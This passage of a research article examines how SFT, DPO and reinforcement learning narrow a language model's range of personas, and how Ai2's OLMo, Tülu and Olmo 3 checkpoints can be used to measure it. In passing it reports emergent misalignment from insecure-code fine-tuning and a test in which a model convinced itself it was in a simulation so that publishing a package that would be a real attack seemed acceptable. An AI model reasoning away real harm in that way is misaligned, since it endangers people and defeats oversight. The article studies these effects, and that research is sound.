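# Measuring how post-training narrows a language model's range of characters, using the open OLMo and Tülu checkpoints

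## How a chat model is trained in stages, and what its range of characters means

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. Repeatedly sampling from those probabilities produces new text. ChatGPT, Claude and other chat products run on such models, but a model that has completed only its first and longest round of training does not behave like a chat product. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add four more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers turn it into an assistant through further rounds of training, collectively called post-training.

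Post-training also narrows the model's range of characters. Before it, a suitable opening line will get the model to write as a bored teenager, a senator or the villain of a novel. Afterwards, nearly every reply comes in the voice of one polite and helpful assistant. To measure how much each round of training contributes to this, researchers need copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) saved between rounds. These copies are called checkpoints, and most developers keep theirs private. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, publishes checkpoints of its OLMo and Tülu models along with the data used in each round.

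### The stages and their objectives

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, such as web pages, books, code and forum threads. At each position, the training procedure computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and adjusts the weights to lower it. The result is a base model. The objective does not weight one kind of writer over another, except by how often each appears in the data. But keeping track of who is speaking helps the model lower its loss. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A model can continue that story well only if it represents what David wants and what Linda does not know.

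Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) follows. Its data are prompts, each paired with a reply that the developer would like to see, and training makes those replies more probable. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^\star(x)\mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y^\star(x)$ its target reply, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to reply $y$. A model free to take any shape would minimise this loss by giving the target reply probability one. Where the data hold several different replies to the same prompt, the minimum reproduces their proportions instead. SFT therefore narrows a model about as much as its examples resemble each other, and examples in a single assistant voice pull towards a single voice.

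Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. Its aim is easier to see in an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). There, developers fit a reward model $r(x,y)$ to people's choices between replies and then train the language model to score well on it. Left unchecked, that would push the language model towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate, so the objective also charges for distance from the starting model:

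$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ over the new model's own replies; it is zero when the two models agree. The number β sets how cheap it is to move away, so a larger β means more pressure. The best possible answer to this problem has a closed form:

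$$\pi^\star(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(\beta\, r(x,y))}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{base}}(y'\mid x)\,\exp(\beta\, r(x,y'))}$$

The formula multiplies each reply's old probability by exp(β × reward), and the denominator makes the results sum to one. DPO optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for $r$ gives the reward that a model's probabilities imply, which is $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. DPO adjusts the weights so that the preferred reply in each pair has the higher implied reward. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) built the pairs for Ai2's post-training recipe, *Tülu 3*, by comparing replies from their own SFT checkpoint with replies from other language models.

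Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes last in that recipe and replaces preferences with an automatic check that ignores tone. Lambert and colleagues, who coined the name, reward a reply only when the check confirms it is correct, for instance that a maths answer matches the known one or that the reply follows a precise formatting instruction.

The scores of the largest Tülu 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, fit this pattern, with DPO mostly improving how judges rate its replies and RLVR mostly improving correctness. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares replies with those of a reference model, it won 30.4% of comparisons after SFT, 49.8% after DPO and 51.4% after RLVR. On MATH, a set of competition problems, its accuracy fell from 63.4% to 59.9% after DPO and then rose to 67.3% after RLVR.

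Each checkpoint in such a chain started from the one before, so the "base" in the formula is usually the previous checkpoint, not the original base model. So a character that DPO has made rare is already rare when RLVR begins.

### Reweighting in numbers

Suppose two characters write all of a model's replies to a prompt. A patient tutor writes 60% of them and a joker writes 40%. The tutor's replies earn a reward of 1 and the joker's earn 0. The formula multiplies the tutor's 0.6 by exp(β), leaves the joker's 0.4 unchanged, and rescales both so that they sum to 1.

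| β | Tutor's share | Joker's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 |

At any finite β the joker's probability stays above zero, but at β = 10 it writes only about one reply in 33,000. A researcher who samples a thousand replies will very probably see none from the joker and may wrongly conclude that it has gone. The characters' starting shares may also be very different for another prompt.

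The outcome depends only on β times the gap between the rewards. A gap of 0.1 at β = 100 has the same effect as a gap of 1 at β = 10, so a slight preference in the data can lead the model to play one character almost every time. Dierking and colleagues point to a small majority among annotators as one source of such a preference. If both characters earn the same reward, their shares stay at 0.6 and 0.4 however large β is, so the ideal optimum narrows the model's range only between characters that earn different rewards.

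This matters for RLVR, which rewards correct answers. Suppose the tutor is right half the time and the joker a quarter of the time. The joker's share then falls from 0.4 to about 0.27 at β = 3, and approaches 0.25 as β grows. By this arithmetic, rewarding correctness can reduce the share of a voice that is worse at maths, but cannot come close to eliminating it.

The formula gives the best reachable probabilities for each prompt separately. Real training runs stop short of these, and changing a network's replies to one prompt also changes its replies to others. Not every recipe keeps the KL penalty, either. The formula therefore indicates only the direction and rough size of the effect, and measuring it precisely requires actual checkpoints.

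### One character out of many

The tutor and the joker are personas. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) define a persona in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* as the hidden characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. By this definition, someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, provided their values stay the same. A model's persona range is the set of characters it can voice and how readily each appears.

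The 2022 essay "Simulators", published under the pseudonym janus, spread the idea that a language model holds many characters but is not itself any of them. The essay was about OpenAI's GPT models, before chat assistants became dominant. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* retells an anecdote from it in which a user asked GPT a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question and got a smart one. Both times GPT was continuing a piece of text, and the second text included a smarter character. janus distinguished the simulator from the characters it simulates. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients*, janus denied that GPT is a role-player behind its masks and said that the role-play happens without anyone doing it.

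Role-play accounts apply this to the assistant. According to *LLMs roleplay characters*, the big laboratories other than Anthropic specified that the assistant should behave cheerfully, tell the truth and avoid embarrassing the company, but left the base model to infer what sort of person talks like that. The result was apparently a character who always uses a customer-service voice.

Marks and his co-authors, who work at the AI company Anthropic, gave the idea its current name but said the idea was not original to them. *The Persona Selection Model* states that pretraining gives a model a probability distribution over personas, which includes various hypotheses about what the assistant is like. Each post-training example, a prompt $x$ with a reply $y$, is then evidence that raises the weight of hypotheses under which the assistant would answer $x$ with $y$ and lowers the weight of hypotheses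 that predict otherwise. The result is a new distribution over assistants, which the text of a conversation can shift further.

This is Bayes' rule, and it has the same form as the reweighting formula. The base probability corresponds to the prior, and exp(β × reward) corresponds to the likelihood. Raising β from 1 to 10 is like counting the same evidence ten times, which explains why strong post-training produces more certainty than the examples alone would justify.

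The account explains some odd experimental results. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as though it were the 19th century, and said there were 38 US states. The training data never mentioned states, but a person who uses those bird names would probably be living at that time, so the examples made the model give more weight to such a character. Training on code with deliberate security holes likewise made models express a wish to harm people. The effect went away when the prompts in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, since writing it on request is no sign of malice.

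*Story Imprinting* (2026) extends this reasoning by fine-tuning a model only on third-person stories about human characters. These stories give no direct evidence about the assistant, but the assistant still picked up traits from characters that resembled it. That is more spillover than simple updating on evidence would predict, and it suggests that the assistant shares internal machinery with the characters in the stories.

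Marks and colleagues do not claim that the assistant is one coherent character, that a model always stays in character, or that post-training adds no abilities. For example, post-training can teach a model Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, which belongs to no persona in the pretraining data. They also leave open whether the assistant persona accounts for everything an AI system does.

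### The rival view: post-training builds something new

Minder et al. already qualify the idea that post-training selects a character. They describe post-training as combining existing fragments of many speakers in the corpus into a new character, which matches no single speaker and may hold values that nobody intended.

A more serious challenge is the amount of reinforcement learning that goes into recent models. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* describes how models that reason at length produce an answer, write "wait", produce a different one, repeat this a few times and choose the best. This routine needs circuits that suppress repetition and circuits that compare candidate answers with the question, and none of these belongs to a character. A persona can still influence which answers the model produces and which it chooses, but large-scale RLVR strengthens the whole routine. The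 essay accepts persona selection as roughly true for now, but predicts that models will resemble any human character less as such training grows.

*RL creates split personas* raises a different problem. It argues that reinforcement learning teaches a model to adopt whichever persona earns the most reward in each context, and that nothing pushes these personas to agree. Its example is an incident during a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model noted in its reasoning text that publishing a certain software package would be a real attack if the internet it could see were real, then talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation. The same model might well give a sensible answer if someone asked it directly whether the environment looked real. The post offers this account as a framing, without new experiments, and calls it far from proven. If it is right, a researcher who measures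 personas only with friendly chat questions will find one consistent assistant and miss the persona the model adopts in a difficult coding task.

The evidence is mixed on whether post-training adds anything new inside the model. Marks and his co-authors cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, which suggests that post-training mostly draws out what is already there. They also cite a study in which small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch. Comparisons of internal features before and after post-training show some that exist only afterwards, often tied to refusals or to the markers of the chat format. In one setting, these made up less than 1% of the total. However, Marks and his co-authors warn that inherited features may be easier for current tools to read, which would make the evidence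 for their theory look stronger than it is.

Their most striking counter-evidence is a coin-flip test. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user offers it a pleasant task on heads and a harmful one on tails, and let the model continue the user's turn up to the result. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, its base model typically gave each side about 50%. A pure simulator with a well-chosen assistant character should have no reason to favor heads, because the user is the one speaking. Some of the assistant's preferences had leaked into the user's turn.

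The two views differ mostly in degree, probably depending on how much reinforcement learning a model has had. Selection looks like the better first approximation for a recipe like Tülu 3, which has a modest RLVR stage on maths and instruction-following, but this is much less clear for the heavily trained reasoning models of 2026. Marks et al. say that, in their experience, their account did not become a worse predictor as post-training expanded during 2025, though they give this as an impression rather than a measurement.

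### Default concentration and steerability

"The model has narrowed" can mean that its default responses have become less varied or, worse, that it also fails to leave that default when the context calls for it. Suppose a cooking assistant always suggests a meat dish when asked for a dinner recipe. If it switches to lentils when a user mentions being vegan, only its default is narrow. An assistant that keeps recommending chicken has the worse problem. Dierking and her co-authors, whose example this adapts, argue that tests on neutral prompts alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

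Default concentration is how far replies to neutral prompts gather on one persona. A common summary is the effective number of personas, which equals 1 when every reply comes from the same persona. Steerability is how reliably the model takes on a persona or viewpoint when asked. A developer may want high default concentration, because customers would be annoyed if a product sometimes replied in an unexpected persona, but few developers intend to reduce steerability.

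The reweighting formula shows how narrowing a model's default character can also make it worse at playing other characters on request. In the tutor and joker example, suppose a user explicitly asks for the joker, so the base model gives the joker a share of 0.999. Suppose also that training on neutral prompts has made the model favour the tutor even on this prompt. At β = 3 the joker still writes 98% of the replies, but at β = 10 it writes only about 4%. If training had also included requests for other voices and rewarded the replies that honoured them, the default could have been just as narrow without the model losing this ability.

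Dierking and her co-authors produced a very similar effect in the laboratory. They took multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, where each option expresses one end of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism, and fine-tuned models towards one end. With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all unseen questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. At first they were easy to steer towards either side, but they became steadily harder to steer towards the opposing one as training went on. In the DPO and RLHF runs, a larger β made the models even harder to steer towards the opposing side at the same number of steps.

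Most of the failures happened because the models had stopped recognising which option matched the viewpoint in the prompt, not because they refused. Fine-tuning only on that recognition task restored much of the lost steerability and left the default mostly unchanged, which is good evidence that steerability and the default are separable. The experiment shows that steerability can be lost, and how, but its rates are weak evidence about ordinary chat models because it used a deliberately one-sided signal on single values, and a whole character combines many.

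### Three degrees of access

How much of this an outsider can measure depends on what the developer has published. In a fully open release, the developer publishes the weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can test the model after every stage, trace a change to the data that might have caused it, and retrain a stage with different data. OLMo is the leading example. Tülu 3 is open in this sense only from SFT onwards, because it starts from Llama 3.1, and Meta has not published that model's pretraining data.

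An open-weight release contains the weights, usually of the finished model and sometimes of the base model too, but not the training data. Researchers can read the model's internal activations and, when the base model is also public, as with Google's Gemma 2 27B, compare the two versions. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) ran text from the finished version of Gemma through the base version and found that the main dimensions of variation between characters were nearly identical in the two, which supports the selection view. But comparing only the base and finished models can't show which training stage moved the model along those dimensions.

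With endpoint access, a researcher can only send prompts to a finished model and read its replies. This is the usual position with the strongest commercial systems. Some developers also sell fine-tuning, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.1 mini, one of the models in the cultural values experiments. This lets an outsider add a stage of training without seeing the earlier ones. In the coin-flip example, anyone with a suitable endpoint could in principle find that Claude Sonnet 4.5 favours heads, but showing that the model had no such bias before post-training required Anthropic's private copy of the base model.

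## What OLMo, Tülu and similar releases publish at each stage

Ai2 has released three families of models with a separate checkpoint after each stage of post-training: Tülu 3 in 2024, OLMo 2 from late 2024, and Olmo 3 (the spelling changed) in November 2025. The releases include the weights, the example replies for SFT, the preference pairs for DPO, the prompts for reinforcement learning, and the code. The checkpoints don't always fit the simple sequence of base, SFT, DPO and RL, and some of the irregularities would invalidate a measurement that ignored them.

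### Tülu 3 and OLMo 2

With Tülu 3, Ai2 post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (8B, 70B and 405B). For each size, it published the weights after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR, along with the data and its post-training code, Open Instruct.

A researcher can measure how far SFT narrowed Llama's range of characters, but Llama's pretraining text is private, so they cannot look up how often a given kind of speaker appeared in it or how many chatbot transcripts it contained. A base model trained on many such transcripts may tend to write in an assistant's voice even before post-training.

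OLMo 2 closes this gap because Ai2 did the pretraining too. According to Ai2's overview page, *OLMo 2*, the training data and code are open and intermediate checkpoints are available. Ai2 trained the 7B and 13B models on up to 5 trillion tokens and the 32B model on up to 6 trillion. It then post-trained the 32B model with Tülu 3.1, an update of the Tülu 3 recipe. The family also includes a 1B model.

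*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on the newer model family, describes OLMo 2's verifiable rewards as limited to maths. OLMo 2's last stage is therefore a fairly clean test of whether rewarding correct answers alone makes some characters rarer. Olmo 3's last stage does not isolate this effect, because some of its rewards come from a judge model that rates chat replies.

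### The Olmo 3 family tree

Every Olmo 3 model descends from Olmo 3 Base, which Ai2 trained at 7B and 32B. Three branches leave it.

The Think branch produces models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Training follows the usual order of SFT from Base, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. At 32B, Ai2 first stopped the reinforcement learning after 750 steps and released the result as Olmo 3 Think. It later resumed the run and released the model from step 2,300 as Olmo 3.1 Think. The additional training took 21 days on 224 GPUs, according to Ai2's launch post, *Olmo 3*.

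The Instruct branch produces models that answer directly and are the closest in the family to an ordinary chatbot. Its SFT stage starts from Think's SFT checkpoint rather than from Base, so the model has already trained for two passes over more than two million reasoning examples before Instruct training begins. The branch then has its own DPO and reinforcement learning stages.

RL-Zero exists only at 7B and goes straight from Base to reinforcement learning. Ai2 trained versions on maths, code, instruction-following, general prompts and a mix of these. In December 2025 it added new maths and code versions from longer runs, under the name Olmo 3.1.

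| Checkpoint | Parent | Sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Think-SFT | Base | 7B, 32B |
| Think-DPO | Think-SFT | 7B, 32B |
| Olmo 3 Think | Think-DPO | 7B, 32B |
| Olmo 3.1 Think | Olmo 3 Think (same run, continued) | 32B |
| Instruct-SFT | Think-SFT | 7B, 32B |
| Instruct-DPO | Instruct-SFT | 7B, 32B |
| Instruct | Instruct-DPO | 7B, 32B |
| RL-Zero | Base | 7B |

The evidence that Instruct-SFT was trained from Think-SFT is weaker at 32B than at 7B. Ettinger and colleagues describe this "warm start" without distinguishing between sizes, but they tested it on an intermediate 7B model, whose average benchmark score rose from 44.5 to 47.8 when Think's SFT came first. Ai2 also says that Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B applies the 7B model's recipe at a larger scale, so the 32B model very probably started from Think-SFT too. If it did, the weights of Instruct-SFT should be much closer to those of Think-SFT than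 to those of Base, which anyone whose results depend on this can check.

Ai2 published the post-training data as Dolci, with one dataset for each stage of each branch and separate 7B and 32B editions of the Think datasets. It also published its evaluation code and training logs. Training the 32B Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, counting from the start of pretraining, and post-training took about nine of those days. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the whole run at $2.75 million. Few university groups could afford to repeat it, but they can download a model from each stage.

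### Material in the data that can shape a character

The table below shows what share of each Olmo 3 dataset is most obviously relevant to the assistant's character, calculated from the prompt counts in the technical report.

| | Think SFT (7B) | Think DPO | Instruct SFT | Instruct DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 2,268,468 | 200,000 | 2,152,112 | 259,922 |
| Safety sets | 4.0% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 10.3% |
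| Prompts from persona descriptions | 9.8% | 10.9% | 11.8% | 12.7% |
| Chats with users or volunteers | 4.0% | 21.2% | 14.4% | 11.8% |

The same three safety sets appear throughout: CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. CoCoNot contains requests that a model should decline or question. The other two mix harmful requests and attempted jailbreaks with harmless prompts that look similar. The safety sets are a small part of every dataset. About 72% of the Think SFT data is maths, science and code.

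The "persona" label on some datasets refers to the user, so these datasets don't give the model practice at speaking as different characters. Following a method from Tülu 3, Ai2 gave a language model a short description of an invented person and asked for a maths problem, coding task or instruction to suit that person. The replies still come from the usual assistant, so a quarter of a million such examples may teach a model to answer a nurse and a chess coach in the same voice.

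Other developers' models generated most of the replies. For the Think SFT data, Ai2 took its maths, code and instruction-following replies largely from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and its chat and safety replies from DeepSeek R1. For Instruct, it replaced older replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A few models therefore account for a very large share of the SFT examples, and Olmo 3's voice is probably, in large part, a blend of theirs.

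Ai2 tried to remove the most obvious traces of the models that generated the replies. It filtered out replies that mentioned other model developers, contained too many Chinese characters, or included reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. It then added 290 prompts about Olmo's own identity. The published data therefore reflect some deliberate decisions about who the assistant is, and researchers could measure their effect by retraining without the filter or the identity prompts.

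For Tülu 3, Ai2 built preference pairs by having a judge model compare replies from several models, but for Olmo 3 Think it took the preferred reply from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on the larger model's replies lowered the average score of a 7B development model from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Evidently the useful signal was in the difference between the two replies. DPO will also pick up any consistent difference in tone between the two Qwen models, even one Ai2 didn't want. Larger models write longer replies, so for the Instruct data Ai2 removed chat pairs whose lengths differed by more than 100 tokens. It also applied its developer-name filter only to the preferred replies, so a rejected reply may still name Qwen as the speaker, and DPO would then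 train the model not to do so.

Ai2's reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 uses general chat prompts as well as prompts with checkable answers. General chat makes up about 20% of the 104,869 Think prompts and 29% of the 171,950 Instruct prompts, and Qwen3 32B scores each reply to these from 0 to 1. Training compares several replies to the same prompt and strengthens those that score above the group's average. On the chat prompts, unlike the maths ones, training directly rewards any habit of style that raises the score.

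Ai2 also dropped the KL penalty from this stage. In the example of the tutor and the joker, that penalty preserved the joker's share. Without it, any mixture of correct replies scores equally well, including one in which the tutor writes them all. The chat reward partly makes up for this, at least for style. Ettinger and colleagues found that training only on instruction-following improved performance on that task but worsened chat scores, while training on the mixed data kept chat scores high.

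Ai2 also removed most of the role-play from the chat prompts for the reinforcement learning stage. Many of these prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. In an intermediate set of 57,819 samples, Natsuki appeared 1,284 times and Monika 1,243 times, and Sayori and Yuri appeared almost as often. All four are characters in *Doki Doki Literature Club*, a visual novel. Ai2 capped each character at ten mentions. This was sensible, but it removed prompts that would have rewarded the model for playing someone else well. Comparing the checkpoints from before and after this stage can show whether steerability suffers. Ai2 also limited WildChat to 35% of the prompt mix for the Instruct preference data.

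### Comparisons that work, and comparisons that don't

The Think branch allows the best stage-by-stage comparison, and it is available at 7B and 32B. If the effective number of personas drops between Base and Think-SFT and then hardly changes, SFT did most of the narrowing. Both sizes were trained on almost the same data, so agreement between them is good evidence that a finding isn't a fluke of one training run.

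Comparing the two 32B Think models also isolates the effect of the amount of reinforcement learning, because Olmo 3.1 Think had the same parent models and prompts as Olmo 3 Think but about three times as many training steps. Olmo 3.1 Think scored higher on safety (83.6, up from 68.8), although the reinforcement learning data contain no safety set, and lower on AlpacaEval (69.1, down from 74.2). Behaviour well outside the explicitly rewarded tasks can evidently shift during this stage, and a persona study could look for similar shifts.

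Comparing RL-Zero with Base shows whether reinforcement learning narrows a model that has never had SFT or DPO. A comparison with Olmo 3 Think 7B is harder to interpret, because Ai2 used different prompts for the two models, so RL-Zero's missing SFT and DPO stages are not the only difference.

Comparing Instruct-SFT with Base does not isolate the effect of ordinary chat data, because Instruct-SFT was trained from Think-SFT. The difference therefore combines two rounds of SFT, the first of them mostly reasoning about maths and code. Comparing Instruct-SFT with Think-SFT isolates the second round, but it shows what chat data does to a model that already has a strong default voice, and the effect on Base may be quite different. The two rounds of training also complicate any figure for the diversity of Instruct's replies.

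Think and Instruct share an SFT stage, so they are not independent examples of post-training. An odd trait found in both may have entered only once, during that stage. Showing that post-training generally produces the trait would require evidence from another model family.

The tree also contains only one order of stages. Ettinger and colleagues tried reinforcement learning directly after SFT, for 1,000 steps at 7B, and got an average score of 71.9, compared with 74.1 with DPO in between. Their list of released models includes neither that variant nor an Olmo 3 model that went straight from Base to SFT on chat data. OLMo 2 is a partial substitute, since its SFT data contains much more ordinary chat than Think's. Otherwise, researchers have to train the missing branches themselves.

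### Breaks in the chain

Olmo 3 Base is an imperfect baseline for measuring the effects of post-training. After pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, Ai2 trained the model on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen maths, code and question-answering, a phase it calls midtraining, and then on long documents. Ai2 included instruction data and reasoning traces in the midtraining mix to prepare the model for post-training. Some of the movement towards an assistant may therefore have happened before SFT began, and a study that starts at Base would miss it. Ai2 also published the intermediate checkpoints, so a careful study would include the model from the end of ordinary pretraining as an extra first stage.

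Two of the checkpoints are averages. At 32B, Ai2 ran midtraining twice in parallel and merged the two sets of weights. It made the final Think-SFT checkpoint as a weighted average of two models trained at different learning rates. The averaging doesn't harm comparisons of replies, but it matters for tracking the weights through training, because neither SFT run passed through the released weights.

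At each stage, Ai2 chose among several versions trained with different learning rates and dataset sizes. It scored them on benchmarks, then tried the best ones on informal questions it calls "vibe tests". For Instruct, it ran reinforcement learning from two DPO candidates, one with the best average score and another with a slightly lower score but better vibe-test results, and chose between the resulting models. The Instruct-DPO checkpoint may therefore not be the final model's parent, which is worth confirming before using it for a before-and-after comparison. Because of the vibe tests, some of the selection for a pleasant character also came from staff preferring one candidate over another, which an analysis of the training data and loss function alone won't account for.

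The worst break in the sequence of released checkpoints is in OLMo 2. One study found that the released 1B SFT model descends from a side branch of pretraining, not from the published final base model. Differences between the two models therefore partly reflect pretraining that only one of them had. Researchers with little computing power are likely to run into this problem because they would choose a small model.

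Model names are a weak guide to which checkpoint a model was trained from, so parentage is worth checking before measuring anything. One test that takes little compute is to measure the distance between the child's weights and those of each candidate parent. If a checkpoint other than the supposed parent is closest, the names are probably wrong.

### Checkpoints inside a stage

End-of-stage checkpoints cannot show whether a change came early or late in the stage. This matters particularly for SFT, because in Dierking and colleagues' experiments the default shifted early and steerability declined later. A checkpoint from the end of SFT would show both effects together.

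Ai2 has released all of its intermediate checkpoints for pretraining, midtraining and the long-document phase. For reinforcement learning, it stores intermediate checkpoints as separate branches of the model's online repository, labelled by training step. Ai2 describes RL-Zero as four series of checkpoints, one each for maths, code, instruction-following and general chat. *Olmo 3*, the Interconnects newsletter post on the launch, lists intermediate checkpoints and training logs as part of every model's release. Anyone planning a study around particular steps should first check the model's branches.

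The releases cover SFT less thoroughly, so outside researchers have rerun its first steps from the published data. A rerun can show the order in which changes appear, but it has its own random seed and usually runs on different hardware. Its later steps may not lead to the checkpoint that Ai2 released, which is itself an average. Ai2 used its pretraining code, OLMo-core, for Olmo 3's SFT and Open Instruct for reinforcement learning, so a replication that uses Open Instruct throughout also departs from the original recipe.

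### Other releases with several stages

Hugging Face released Zephyr in 2023 with separate SFT and DPO checkpoints, and Ai2 did the same for Tülu 2 later that year. These older families are useful for the narrow question of how DPO changes an SFT model. Neither has a reinforcement learning stage, and both start from another company's base model (Mistral 7B for Zephyr and Llama 2 for Tülu 2) whose pretraining data are private. Their age makes them less useful for predicting how current models behave, but they provide a contrast with newer ones. In 2023, developers used DPO mostly to make replies pleasant, whereas Ai2 used it in Olmo 3 Think to improve reasoning.

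SmolLM3, also from Hugging Face, is a more recent 3B model with open data. Ettinger and colleagues note that its post-training used SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning. Experiments on a model this small take little compute, but small models may be poor at voicing many characters even before post-training, so they would have less range to lose.

Ettinger and colleagues count Stanford's Marin and the Swiss-built Apertus as fully open, like Olmo. They compare Marin only as a base model, and its main use here would be as a starting point for a researcher's own post-training. Apertus has chat versions at 8B and 70B, but their low scores suggest fairly light post-training. The 70B version scored 19.9 on AlpacaEval, against 59.8 for Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B. Apertus would therefore be a weak test of how much heavy post-training narrows a model.

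The most promising new model family is K2 Horizon, which the Abu Dhabi research institute IFM released in September 2026. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* describes six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters, and lists weights, data, code and intermediate checkpoints as part of the release. Testing the largest model could show whether findings from 32B models carry over to models closer to commercial systems. A persona study would first need to confirm that the release includes checkpoints saved between the post-training stages, because "intermediate checkpoints" often means only those from pretraining.

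### Ai2 since Olmo 3.1

Ai2 does not appear to have released a successor to Olmo 3.1 with a full set of post-training stages. In March 2026 it announced Olmo Hybrid, a model with a redesigned architecture, and most of its other headline releases that year were for robotics, web agents and science. In October it published Olmo-core 3, open code for training large mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network works on each token, so Ai2 may be preparing a bigger Olmo.

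The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* reports that in March 2026 Microsoft hired Ai2's former chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and Hannaneh Hajishirzi, who led OLMo. It also reports that Ai2's main funder, a $3.1 billion foundation created under the instructions of the institute's founder, Paul Allen, prefers applied AI to expensive foundation models and is moving from annual funding to project proposals. This threatens releases like Olmo 3, which are valuable to researchers because they include parts that few customers would ask for, such as the weights after SFT.

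However, GeekWire reported that all programmes planned for 2026 had full funding, and that the changes did not affect a five-year, $152 million project in which the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia are paying Ai2 to build open models for science. The project's computing cluster began operating in May, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026). GeekWire also reported that the interim chief executive, Peter Clark, said that month that Ai2 remained committed to open models. Ai2 may still not release a checkpoint for every stage of future models.

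Two smaller open releases came out at the end of 2026. One is DR Tulu 2, a 4B research agent released on 1 December. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* links to its model, code and data. Ai2 trained it entirely in simulated search environments, so we can learn little from it about general chat.

Olmicro, released the day before, is more useful for work on personas. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five base models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints in total. Ai2 used the same three-phase recipe at every size and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for most of training. Researchers would have to do the SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning themselves, but they would then control every stage and could save as many checkpoints as they have storage for. Post-training also takes little compute at this scale, since even pretraining the smallest model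 takes only about a day on one machine with eight GPUs.

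## How to set up a stage-by-stage measurement

To measure narrowing stage by stage, a researcher gives every checkpoint in a lineage the same prompts, identifies which character wrote each reply, and compares each checkpoint with its parent. Most of the work is making sure that differences between checkpoints come from their weights and not from the prompt format, the sampling settings or the model that labels the replies.

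### From a lineage to a table of shares

The researcher first picks a lineage and confirms each checkpoint's parent, because comparing a checkpoint with the wrong parent can reverse a result. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled replies from 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints at 7B and measured how much the replies to each prompt differed in meaning. Instruct-SFT was trained from Think-SFT and had more varied replies, so the Instruct SFT stage widened the range. Comparing Instruct-SFT with Base would wrongly suggest that this stage narrowed the range, because Instruct-SFT had less variety than Base.

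The next step is to choose a fixed set of prompts. To measure default concentration, the prompts should be neutral, giving no hint about who should reply, such as a request for advice on a quarrel with a flatmate. Measuring steerability requires another set that names the character the user wants. Neither set should overlap with the training data, since a checkpoint that has memorised a reply will show less variety on that prompt. Researchers can check for overlap when a release is fully open. Karouzos and his co-authors searched Ai2's post-training data for runs of 13 words from their 15 tests. They found almost no matches for most tests, but matches in the Instruct SFT data covered about 30% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

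The list of personas must also stay the same for every checkpoint. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) sorts replies to people with personal problems into five kinds. A judge model scores how comforting or confrontational each reply is and how far it supports the person's own judgement, and a fixed table turns the two scores into a label. "Healer", for example, covers replies that comfort the person and help them think. These labels describe the stance of a single reply, whereas a persona in Minder and colleagues' sense persists across everything a speaker writes. To capture that persistence, a researcher could ask several questions in one conversation and label the conversation as a whole.

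Then the researcher samples many replies per prompt from every checkpoint (Karouzos et al. took 16) and has a judge model label them, without showing it which checkpoint wrote each one. For models that reason at length before answering, the judge should see only the final answer. The reasoning may well have its own voice, but Base and Instruct produce no comparable text.

### The effective number of personas

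Let $p_c$ be the share of replies with persona $c$. The effective number of personas is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

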